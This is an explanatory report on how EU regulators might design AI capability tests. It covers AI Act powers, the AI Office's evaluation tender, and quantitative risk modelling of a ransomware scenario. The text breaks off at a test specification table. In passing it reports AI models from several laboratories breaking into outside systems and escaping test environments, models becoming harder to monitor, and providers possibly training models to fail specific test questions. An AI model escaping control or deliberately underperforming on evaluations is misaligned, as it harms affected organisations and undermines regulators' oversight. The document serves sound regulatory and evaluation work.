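# Designing tests of AI model capability for regulators, from risk model to measurement

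## What regulators need from tests of model capability

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as find a software flaw or plan a laboratory experiment. AI companies, academics and government institutes run many of these tests, mostly to compare models or follow progress over time. Regulators need them as evidence for decisions about particular models. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to make a model safer or withdraw it from the European market, but it first needs evidence that the model poses a serious risk. The Commission's AI Office gathers this evidence.

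Most existing tests supply such evidence only indirectly. If a model solves 70% of a set of hacking puzzles, the AI Office learns something about the model and the puzzles, but its decision concerns the danger to hospitals and accountants' offices. Inferring that danger from the score takes a good deal of reasoning. Designing a test for a regulator largely means writing that reasoning down in advance, where others can check it, and then choosing a measurement that bears on it.

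### Capability, risk and harm

A capability is something a model can do, and a harm is damage to someone or something. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, as defined in Article 3 of the AI Act. People often confuse capability with risk, as in "it can write malicious code, so it is dangerous".

For an electric bicycle, the capability is the speed it reaches under motor power, and the harm is a pedestrian's broken hip. The risk depends partly on the speed, but also on the brakes and on how many people share the path, so on an empty airfield the same bicycle endangers hardly anyone except its rider.

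A road authority that wanted to regulate these bicycles would start with a **risk model**, a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm, with estimates attached to its parts. In this case, a rider travels fast on a shared path, a pedestrian steps out, the rider fails to stop in time, and the collision injures someone. The authority would estimate how often riders travel fast on shared paths, how much more often they fail to stop in time at 45 km/h than at 25 km/h, and how severe the injuries are. It cannot count injuries from a bicycle that nobody has bought yet, but it can measure the bicycle's top speed. Top speed therefore serves as a **risk indicator**, a measurable quantity that gives indirect evidence about a part of the risk model. The research literature calls this a "key risk indicator" (KRI).

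A **benchmark** is a standard set of tasks on which testers can score and compare different products. For electric bicycles, it might be a fixed course that every bicycle rides. An **instrument** is the benchmark plus what testers need to make a decision from a ride: a fixed procedure (the rider's weight, the charge in the battery), a scoring rule, and a rule for interpreting the result. A **threshold** is a level of measured capability or estimated risk at which somebody has to take a stated action. In the EU, the threshold for an ordinary electric bicycle is 25 km/h, the speed at which its motor must stop helping, and faster machines generally fall under the rules for mopeds.

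The test procedure deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it affects the result. A manufacturer who tests an electric vehicle with a half-empty battery will report a lower top speed, and a teenager who unlocks the software will get a higher one. The problem is worse for AI models, because their performance depends heavily on the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers provide. The effort to get a model's best performance is called capability elicitation.

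Ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses are a good example for assessing AI risk. Criminals get into a firm's network, encrypt its files and demand payment for the key. A risk scenario is one specific path to harm, with an actor, a target and a method. Here, the actor might be a small gang of modest skill, the target an accounting firm with fifty staff, and the method an attack that starts with a deceptive email. Several events must occur before the firm suffers any loss, and each is a scenario step. Hacking puzzles give evidence about one or two of these steps, but not about whether the firm kept backups.

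### What EU law provides for

The heaviest duties for model makers fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal class for the most capable models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that technical methods, including indicators and benchmarks, show that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data and computing budget, its results on benchmarks and evaluations, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach, which is presumed to give it a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

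In most cases, the Act as adopted relies on a simpler rule, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. This gives training compute legal force as a risk indicator. A company can calculate it before training ends, and nobody has to agree on a test. But it is a very crude indicator, and doesn't show whether a model would be more useful for poisoning people or for ransomware attacks.

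Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives five examples of systemic risks: cyber offence, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

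The requirement for "standardised protocols" is hard to meet in a field with few settled standards. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

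Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to identifying the systemic risks that a model might pose and writing risk scenarios for them. They then evaluate the model, build risk models based on the scenarios using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. Finally, they compare the outcome with acceptance criteria from their own safety frameworks. The chapter also requires evaluation results to be internally valid (they reflect the model and not a quirk of the set-up), externally valid (they carry over to conditions outside the test), and reproducible by others. Elicitation must be strong enough to match what realistic misusers could achieve.

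The weak point for regulators is that providers may express their risk estimates as probability distributions, scores or matrices, in numbers or in words. One company can send the AI Office a distribution of expected losses from ransomware, another can send a color-coded risk matrix, and both can be in compliance.

Articles 91 to 93 set out the Commission's own powers. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the information it holds is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through a programming interface or by further means, up to the source code. According to the Act's recitals, independent experts might carry out these evaluations on the AI Office's behalf (European Union, 2024). Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply, to mitigate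 a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand mitigation only if the evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", so any test that the AI Office commissions has to provide evidence strong enough to support such a concern.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only if those fail.

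### The first requests

The AI Office used Article 91 almost at once. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ties the figure of 30 to copyright. In an interview for that article, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions, so the figure should not be read as a count of safety inquiries.

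As Virkkunen described them, the safety questions were about company practices: how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get and what happens to their recommendations, and how companies monitor use after release. The AI Office will learn a lot from the answers about how carefully a company works, but someone has to test a given model to find out how much it would help a ransomware gang.

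During the summer, models from several laboratories broke into outside organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts over whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

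### How a regulator's needs differ from a developer's

A developer tests its own model to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. It knows the model well, can quickly rerun a doubtful test, and can allow for an imprecise measurement by adding a wide safety margin. Because the developer makes the decision itself, the evidence mainly has to convince its own managers.

The AI Office supervises many companies and has to treat them alike. If it restricts one model and leaves a competitor's on the market, it must be able to justify the different treatment, which it can rarely do using tests that each company designed for itself. It needs both models to be tested on the same tasks, in the same way, and with comparable effort to elicit their capabilities.

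Regulators also need results that do not come from the company under examination. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' self-declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The signatories campaign for strict enforcement, but their description is accurate, since under the Code a provider models the risk, tests for it and judges whether it is acceptable. Outside evaluators reduce this reliance on the provider somewhat, if they are independent. The AI Office consulted experts in 2026 on what independence and qualifications to require of them (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

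Regulators should keep at least part of their tests private. Public test questions end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers scores too high. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is more worrying. A provider that knows the questions could train its model to refuse or fail those specific questions while leaving the underlying capability intact. A developer that wants accurate results has little reason to do this, but a regulator can't assume that every provider wants them.

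The last requirement is that the result survive a challenge, which is harder when the test questions are secret. Under Article 94 and the market-surveillance rules to which it refers, the Commission must state the exact grounds of a measure and normally hear the provider first. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine in full. A company that stands to lose the European market will ask which questions its model answered, who marked the answers, and why 60% was too much when 55% was not. Saying that the questions are confidential would be a weak reply. The AI Office could publish the procedure, the scoring rule and some sample items while withholding the rest, but it would still have to defend the items that nobody outside has seen. It must also decide before the test begins what level of risk each score indicates and what legal action would follow.

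### The AI Office's tender

The AI Office is buying much of this from outside. Its own resources are modest. The European Commission (2026) expects to offer about 40 contract posts in 2027 for enforcing the whole Act. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

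The purchase went out as tender EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reported. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, has six lots:

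| Lot | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks |
| 2 | Cyber offence |
| 3 | Loss of control |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks |
| 6 | Software, cloud support and methods for evaluating models, especially as agents that act through tools |

The first five lots share a list of tasks in a sensible order. Contractors first hold risk modelling workshops with the AI Office. These workshops must produce a risk model, risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds to guide the work on evaluations. In the ransomware case, which falls under Lot 2, officials and contractors would decide which gangs and firms they are worried about before anyone wrote a test question. The contractors then develop new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission and fit existing public evaluations into the same risk framework, a step called "onboarding"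 in the notice.

A reference procedure and a reporting template come next, and these probably do the most for comparability. The contractors also carry out larger studies on request, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much more people achieve with access to a model than without it. Finally, regular briefings keep the AI Office informed of new models, elicitation techniques and incidents. The notice leaves open what legal weight the thresholds will carry, which matters a good deal because a threshold from a workshop falls short of a "serious and substantiated concern".

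Lot 1 went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling, as partners, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. Over three years, SecureBio will contribute established tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, build new ones where coverage has gaps, and measure human experts' performance for comparison (SecureBio, 2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on Lot 4. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work, with collaborators including TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark. That work runs from January 2026 to late 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The awards for the remaining lots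 are less well documented.

Split evenly, the budget comes to roughly €500,000 per lot per year, which has to pay for workshops, private tests, human comparisons and the occasional uplift study. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect about seven months into the three-year contracts, so it may have to make early decisions using tests that are still being developed. The European Commission has since promised a dedicated call to establish an EU evaluation capacity, as part of its action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

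### British and American counterparts

The British government put chemical and biological evaluations out to tender in 2024, a year before the Commission's call. Britain's main testing body is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It works inside a government department and tests models largely by agreement with their developers. It cannot fine a company or withdraw a model, so companies have no need to challenge its tests in court. The tests still have to be informative, and ministers and developers have to trust them, but the institute is freer to experiment and to change a test when it finds a better one.

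The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, likewise has no statutory power comparable to Article 93. It had already awarded SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations before the Commission chose the same company. Sharing a supplier could make US and EU results easier to compare, but it could also introduce the same blind spot into both governments' assessments.

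## Building the risk model from scenarios, steps and a baseline without AI

The contractors' first task under the AI Office's tender is to build a risk model with the Office. No standard way to model AI risk exists yet, but SaferAI has published a detailed method. SaferAI also leads the CBRN consortium's risk modelling, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), so some of the risk models that reach the AI Office will probably follow its method.

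*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps. In the first three, the modellers choose risk scenarios, split each one into parts, and estimate every part as it would be without AI. A regulator can do all of this before there is a model to test. The last three steps convert test scores into estimates of risk.

### Risk models and safety cases

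*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modelling into building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity. Most published work on AI does only one of these. Companies report what their models can do, often at length, but rarely connect test scores to a detailed path to harm.

Some companies are starting to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Touzet and colleagues do not accept them as a substitute for risk models. Whoever writes a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that credibly supports the claim, and can argue convincingly without having looked at every way things could go wrong. Risk modellers try to map those ways first. A safety case can cite a risk model as evidence, but a regulator who receives only the safety case will have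 trouble seeing what its writer never considered.

Touzet and colleagues also studied five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine estimated probabilities with hard guarantees against unacceptable events. Engineers can give such guarantees for a reactor because they designed its parts. AI developers train their models and can explain little of what happens inside them, so for now an AI regulator has to rely more on the estimates. It should treat them with some suspicion, because people tend to give precise-looking numbers too much weight.

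### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues take the actor, target and method of each scenario from existing lists. The actors come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, running from hobbyists (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, such as finance, health care and defence. The methods come from a study of real incidents in which attackers tried to use AI. Combining the five actors, sixteen sectors and seven methods gives 560 possible scenarios.

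560 scenarios are too many to model in detail, so the team drops implausible combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favours those that have been common in the past. It then considers whether AI could make attackers more capable, let them attack more often, or let them do something that was impossible before. The companion report on cyber attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), narrows the list to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, so that the modellers can see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended organisations.

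Choosing the scenarios took more judgement than the grid suggests. The list of methods fit badly because phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack, so the team wrote new descriptions with cyber security experts. The team also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a real difference. That makes sense if the aim is to find danger, but it means the average over the nine scenarios doesn't measure the effect of AI on cyber crime in general.

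The nine scenarios also do not add up to total cyber risk, because experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, and each added detail makes a scenario cover fewer possible cases. The grid does make the gaps visible, so a critic can pick a combination and ask why it is missing.

Murray and colleagues measure all harm in US dollars, which makes the scenarios comparable. But a ransomware attack on a hospital can kill people, and a model in dollars leaves out those deaths unless someone assigns them a dollar value.

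### Attacks without a precedent

Choosing scenarios by their history can miss cases where AI allows something nobody has done before, which may be where it is most dangerous. Murray and colleagues mention one scenario, suggested by experts, that a modeller would not find through crime statistics. In it, an AI agent itself attacks self-driving cars with AI worms, programs that spread from machine to machine.

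The authors concede the bias but reply that their estimates cover only the next twelve months, and that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over such a short period. They also deliberately included a few novel elements in their scenarios.

This is a reasonable defence of a forecast that someone renews every year, but a regulator that buys tests under a three-year contract needs more. All nine scenarios in the paper, which dates from December 2025, have a human attacker, but no criminal was directing the models in the laboratory break-ins of the following summer. A small share of the attacks could also cause a large share of the harm, and Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates risk where rare, extreme losses dominate.

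Adding novel scenarios helps only to a limited extent. For a familiar crime, experts only have to estimate a change from the baseline. If nobody has ever carried out an attack, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so experts have to estimate absolute numbers. Any list will also omit attacks that nobody has thought of. The AI Office could reserve a few places for unprecedented scenarios and report those estimates separately, with wide ranges.

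### Splitting a scenario into parts

Once the modellers have a scenario, they split it into four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

Murray and colleagues could merge the first two quantities into a single number of attacks, but AI may affect them differently. It may tempt new people into crime, and it may let existing gangs work faster. Multiplying the four quantities treats them as independent, which isn't quite true. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably take them up, but the model leaves this link out to keep the calculation manageable.

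Ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses is one of the nine scenarios, and the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI. In SaferAI's scenario, the firm has 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and it generally gets the basics of cyber security right. The attackers are a gang of about ten people with a million dollars. They get in through unpatched software on an internet-facing system rather than a deceptive email. They rent their ransomware from a larger criminal group, and they copy the firm's files before encrypting them so that they can also threaten to publish them.

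To estimate this risk, the modellers need the number of such gangs, the number of firms each gang attacks in a year, the probability of each step in the scenario, and the harm. The harm is the ransom plus the cost of recovery, which a firm bears even if it refuses to pay the ransom.

The steps come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Murray and colleagues drop any of its fourteen categories that the attack can succeed without or that another step already covers. For example, avoiding detection matters throughout an attack, so they count it within the other steps. A separate step would lower the probability twice for the same failure.

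### When every step must succeed and when one is enough

Engineers have two standard ways of arranging events. They build a fault tree by starting with the accident and working backwards to find what must have happened before each event. They build an event tree by starting with a first event and working forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it holds or fails.

A fault tree for ransomware would start with the firm's encrypted files and work back through the gang's spread across the network to how it first got in. An event tree might start when the gang finds an unpatched system, then branch on whether the antivirus software stops the attack, whether anyone reads the alert, and whether the firm has a backup that the gang can't reach. The outcomes would range from a failed attack to the firm closing permanently. Analysts often use both, since fault trees are good for finding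 the causes of a given harm and event trees for finding the consequences of a given event. Murray and colleagues use a procedure close to a fault tree for the probability of success.

The branches of a fault tree meet at "gates", which determine how to combine their probabilities. At an AND gate every step must succeed, so the modeller multiplies together each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps have worked. If four steps each have an 80% chance, the attacker has a 41% chance overall.

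At an OR gate, any one route is enough, and the attacker can try them all. The probability that at least one works is 1 minus the probability that all of them fail. Suppose a deceptive email gets a gang into a network 30% of the time and unpatched software 40% of the time. The gang's probability of getting in is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases in which trying one route rules out the others. If the gang could try only one of these two routes, its chance would be at most 40%.

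These rules involve simplifications that can make the estimate too high or too low. The OR calculation assumes that the routes fail independently, but a firm with a good security team may well block both, in which case 58% is too high. Murray and colleagues set the "leak", a small probability for routes that nobody has listed, to zero for simplicity, so every forgotten route makes their estimate too low. They also treat each step as either a success or a failure, but one of their reviewers remarked that a gang that gets about 60% of the files it wanted often has enough for extortion.

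### Several routes through one stage of a biological attack

The choice of gate matters most where a stage is hard. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion of controls. In their model, the attack succeeds only if every stage does. An attacker may have several ways to complete acquisition or delivery, so they put an OR gate inside each of those two stages.

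Suppose, for example, that there are three independent routes through acquisition, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 27%, so a modeller who considers only one route and enters 10% underestimates this stage by a factor of 2.7. Because the stage probabilities are multiplied together, the estimate for the whole attack is too low by the same factor. If the modeller makes the same mistake at delivery, with three similar routes, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than seven.

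An expert who estimates the chance of getting through acquisition by any means avoids the mistake of using the estimate for one route as the estimate for the whole stage. Anterola and colleagues say that whether the routes can replace each other is a contested judgement that plausibly depends on the actor. An actor who lacks the skill for one route may also lack it for the others, in which case the OR gate gives a figure that is too high.

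The chain also shows where AI could increase the risk most. Perfect advice on planning that already succeeds half the time can at most double the probability of the whole attack, while help with a later stage that succeeds one time in fifty could raise it much more. Anterola and colleagues find the tightest limits in acquisition, formulation and delivery, which depend on physical materials and hands-on skill. They warn that this protection is weakening because biological design tools and automated laboratories turn some practical problems into problems of information.

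### How finely to divide the steps

A modeller can split steps almost indefinitely, and some splitting is useful. Narrow steps are easier to think about than broad ones, and they make it clearer where a defence would help. Most importantly for test design, they are easier to match with benchmarks, which usually measure narrow skills.

A detailed model contains only what the modeller thought of. An expert who estimates how often gangs get into a firm's network can draw on past incidents, whatever techniques the gangs used. If the same expert instead estimates each technique on a list, the total leaves out every technique that is not listed. Experts may also imagine different attacks. If one imagines a fast, noisy break-in and another a slow, quiet one, their combined estimates describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Detail also requires more work from the experts. In the ransomware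 scenario, each expert had to give about fifty estimates, in two rounds.

Murray and colleagues generally stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it and the risk model captures the different ways AI could affect it. They also stop when data exist for the whole step but not for its parts, because they couldn't use those data if they split it further. They keep the steps broad for state attackers because outsiders rarely know how those attacks proceed. In the ransomware scenario, they split only the last category, separating file encryption from extortion, because a language model might help a gang negotiate but would help little with encryption.

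Even these fairly broad steps can be hard to estimate. A gang may have to gain extra rights on several machines, and the expert has to combine all those attempts into one probability. A regulator could check the result with little extra effort by also asking some experts to estimate the success rate of the whole attack. If their figure is far from the product of the step probabilities, something is probably missing from the model or counted twice.

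### Estimating the world without AI

Murray and colleagues base the baseline risk on imagined attackers who have no AI, or only AI that fails even the easiest benchmark task used later. Subtracting this baseline from the risk with AI gives the risk that AI adds. A regulator needs to know the added risk because it can't reasonably restrict a model over crimes that would have happened anyway.

Police forces, security companies and journalists publish many figures on ransomware, but few of these measure the quantities the risk model uses. To estimate the number of gangs, the team starts from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware. It assumes that 200 of these are gangs of the right size, that 40% of those gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of that group both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through unpatched software. That leaves about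 ten gangs, with a range from 1 to 40. The share that both encrypts and steals data is especially uncertain. The figures the team collected on data theft run from 30% to 96%, partly because they measure different things, and a value near 90% would have doubled the number of gangs.

The team estimated the number of attempted attacks a year in three ways. The estimate was about 150 based on a ten-person gang's working capacity, 350 based on records of past successes, and 400 based on the gang's need for a steady income. The team settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

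The figure of 350 attempts a year assumes a gang of ten people, three or four successful attacks per person per year, and a success rate of about one in ten. But several of its sources count attacks per affiliate, and in this model an affiliate is the whole gang. Counted that way, the same calculation gives 35 attempts a year, which is below the bottom of the range. The team gave more weight to working capacity, which limits the effect on the estimate. An outsider can find such a problem only because the team wrote down its numbers and reasoning.

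For the steps, the team arrived at these estimates:

| Step in the ransomware scenario | Most likely probability | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerable firm | 100% | 100% |
| Preparing tools | 100% | 100% |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running the gang's programs | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
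| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the machines | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the firm's data | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting the firm to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

Success at the first two steps is certain by definition, because a gang that finds no target or has no tools never makes an attempt. Its failure lowers the number of attempts instead. The ranges for the next three steps are wide because the evidence is thin, and the team's own notes on some of the steps warn that the sources are weak.

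The baseline will also be hard to keep up to date. Most of the data come from the two or three years before the report, when few criminals used AI. Newer statistics include criminals who do, so modellers who switch to them no longer have a baseline without AI. If they keep the older data, they miss any improvement in firms' defences.

### A check with three false estimates

One expert reviewed each baseline model. To test whether such a review catches errors, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. They raised the chance of running the gang's programs from 50% to 85% and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and lowered the chance of collecting files from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process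 works, at least for cyber security.

One reviewer can't show that. The team had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, which an ordinary reviewer would not expect. Two of his objections were mild. He called the 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%, and he thought the 90% was a little high too. Heclearly disagreed only about collecting files, a step the team had changed from very likely to unlikely.

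The paper also does not report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates. A reviewer who finds every estimate a little high will flag any that someone has raised, even if they know little about ransomware.

His suggestion of 60% is nearer to the original 50% than to the false 85%, but still above the original. He may have thought 50% was too low, or the false number may have raised his estimate. Murray and colleagues worry about this second effect, known as anchoring, whenever experts review a finished model instead of building their own. A better check would use several reviewers, give some of them a version with no false values, and count false alarms as well as false values caught. The AI Office could ask its contractors for this at little cost.

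### Where the baseline is missing

Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts can't look up how often attackers get through a given stage. To estimate a baseline, they have to imagine a person with certain skills and judge how that person would fare. Anterola and colleagues point out that none of the main quantities (attempts, success rate, harm) is observable, so nobody can test the model against outcomes. Murray and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, because the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on the risk. But that limit applies only to the risk as a whole, and doesn't show whether would-be attackers failed at acquisition, failed at delivery or never tried.

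For loss of control over an AI system, the risk without AI is zero, so the whole risk counts as added risk. Experts can't express it as a multiple of the baseline and have to estimate absolute probabilities, as they do for attacks without a precedent. The actor in the model is now the AI system, and the number of gangs might become the number of running copies with enough access to do damage.

Bow-tie analysis, one of the tools Touzet and colleagues describe, suits this case fairly well. The modeller puts a critical event in the middle, here the moment when people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. A fault tree on the left shows the causes and an event tree on the right shows the consequences, with safeguards on both sides. The break-ins of summer 2026 could provide a first rough count for some of the events on the left, but the right-hand side still rests almost entirely on judgement.

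Harmful manipulation does have a baseline, since people spread propaganda and ran scams long before AI. Murray and colleagues believe their method applies to it because it involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyber attacks. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with branches for convincing fake videos, human checks that fail to spot them, and algorithms that spread them. The sketch is plausible, but it would be hard to put numbers on. Unlike an attempt to break into a network, which either succeeds or fails, a campaign shifts many people's opinions slightly, and it is often unclear afterwards whether it changed the result.

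The method is least suited to harms that build up gradually across a whole society, with no single event that marks them, such as bias and labour market disruption. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for these. The contractors for the AI Office's sociotechnical lot will therefore need a different method or much narrower scenarios, such as one large employer that uses a model to screen job applicants.

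## From a scenario step to the specification of a test

SaferAI's ransomware scenario has twelve steps, and a good test of any one can take months to build. The AI Office has roughly €500,000 a year for each risk area, so its contractors will have to leave many steps untested. They should test the steps where an AI model could help attackers a lot. Those are usually steps that attackers now find expensive or often fail at.

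### Bottlenecks in past attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looks for the steps in a cyberattack that take attackers a lot of resources. The team, at Google DeepMind, began with more than 12,000 cases in which real attackers had tried to use AI, and added other records of attacks. It then chose seven types of attack, favouring those that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They include phishing, malware (which covers ransomware) and attacks through software flaws that nobody has reported yet. The team compares the seven types to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, with AI changing the price of each item.

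To estimate costs, the team divided an attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the tools), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and the attackers' final actions. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat thirteen famous attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, they estimated the expenses and the number of days a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. The team priced the days at a salary of $500,000 and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

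Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and accounted for 19%. Installation accounted for 3%. These figures are rough because only one or two experts made the original estimates for each attack. The 10% cut-off for a bottleneck is also low, since the average share across seven phases is 14%.

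The choice of attacks probably matters more than either problem. All thirteen caused or could have caused exceptional damage, and state spies carried out several of them. A gang that extorts money from accounting firms has different costs. In SaferAI's scenario, the gang rents its ransomware, so it does little of the expensive preparation itself. A regulator that adopted Google's ranking unchanged could spend its money testing whether AI models can do work that the gang outsources. It would do better to redo the ranking with attacks like those in its own scenarios.

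Rodriguez and colleagues next picked fifty hacking tasks from the private library of the testing company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) to test the bottleneck skills. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved eleven of them. It did best, at 40%, on tasks about avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, and worst, at 6%, on exploiting software flaws. The team proposes to score models by how much time and skill they save an attacker, but it reports solve rates for these tasks, which can't be converted into savings without also knowing how long a person would have needed.

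Bottlenecks move as models improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model averaged 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws but only 52% on evasion, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The tasks differ from those of 2025, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the relative weakness seems to have shifted from exploiting flaws to avoiding detection.

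### Cost or probability

Murray and colleagues put more weight on the probability that each step succeeds than on the effort it takes, and suggest that probability may work across more kinds of risk. The two measures can rank steps differently. Negotiating a ransom takes a gang little work, but in SaferAI's baseline it fails 70% of the time. Looking for vulnerable firms can take weeks, but it always succeeds.

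A step's probability of success also limits how much AI could add. If a step succeeds with probability *p*, perfect help with it multiplies the whole attack's chance of success by 1/*p*. In SaferAI's baseline, this factor is 3.3 for getting the firm to pay, 2 for running the gang's programs, 1.7 for getting into the network and 1.1 for collecting files. A test of file collection could therefore barely change the estimated chance of success, however well the model did.

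This calculation leaves out speed. Suppose a gang spends 60% of its time on one phase of an attack, and AI halves the time that phase takes. Each attack then takes 30% less time, so the gang can attempt about 1.4 times as many attacks with the same success rate. In SaferAI's formula, such savings raise the number of attempts, not the probability of success. Testers can record time and cost in the same runs in which they count successes, so a regulator doesn't have to choose between measuring speed and measuring success.

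The regulator should also consider how uncertain the existing estimate for each step is. Murray and colleagues point out that a risk model can show where another evaluation would reduce uncertainty the most. Running the gang's programs is a good candidate for a test because SaferAI's range for it is so wide. Getting the firm to pay leaves more room for improvement, but it depends heavily on the firm's backups and how its managers respond to pressure, which are hard to simulate.

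### A specification for one step

A specification records what a test is supposed to show before anyone builds it. The example below is for the step in which the gang gets its programs running, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the specification | Entry |
|---|---|
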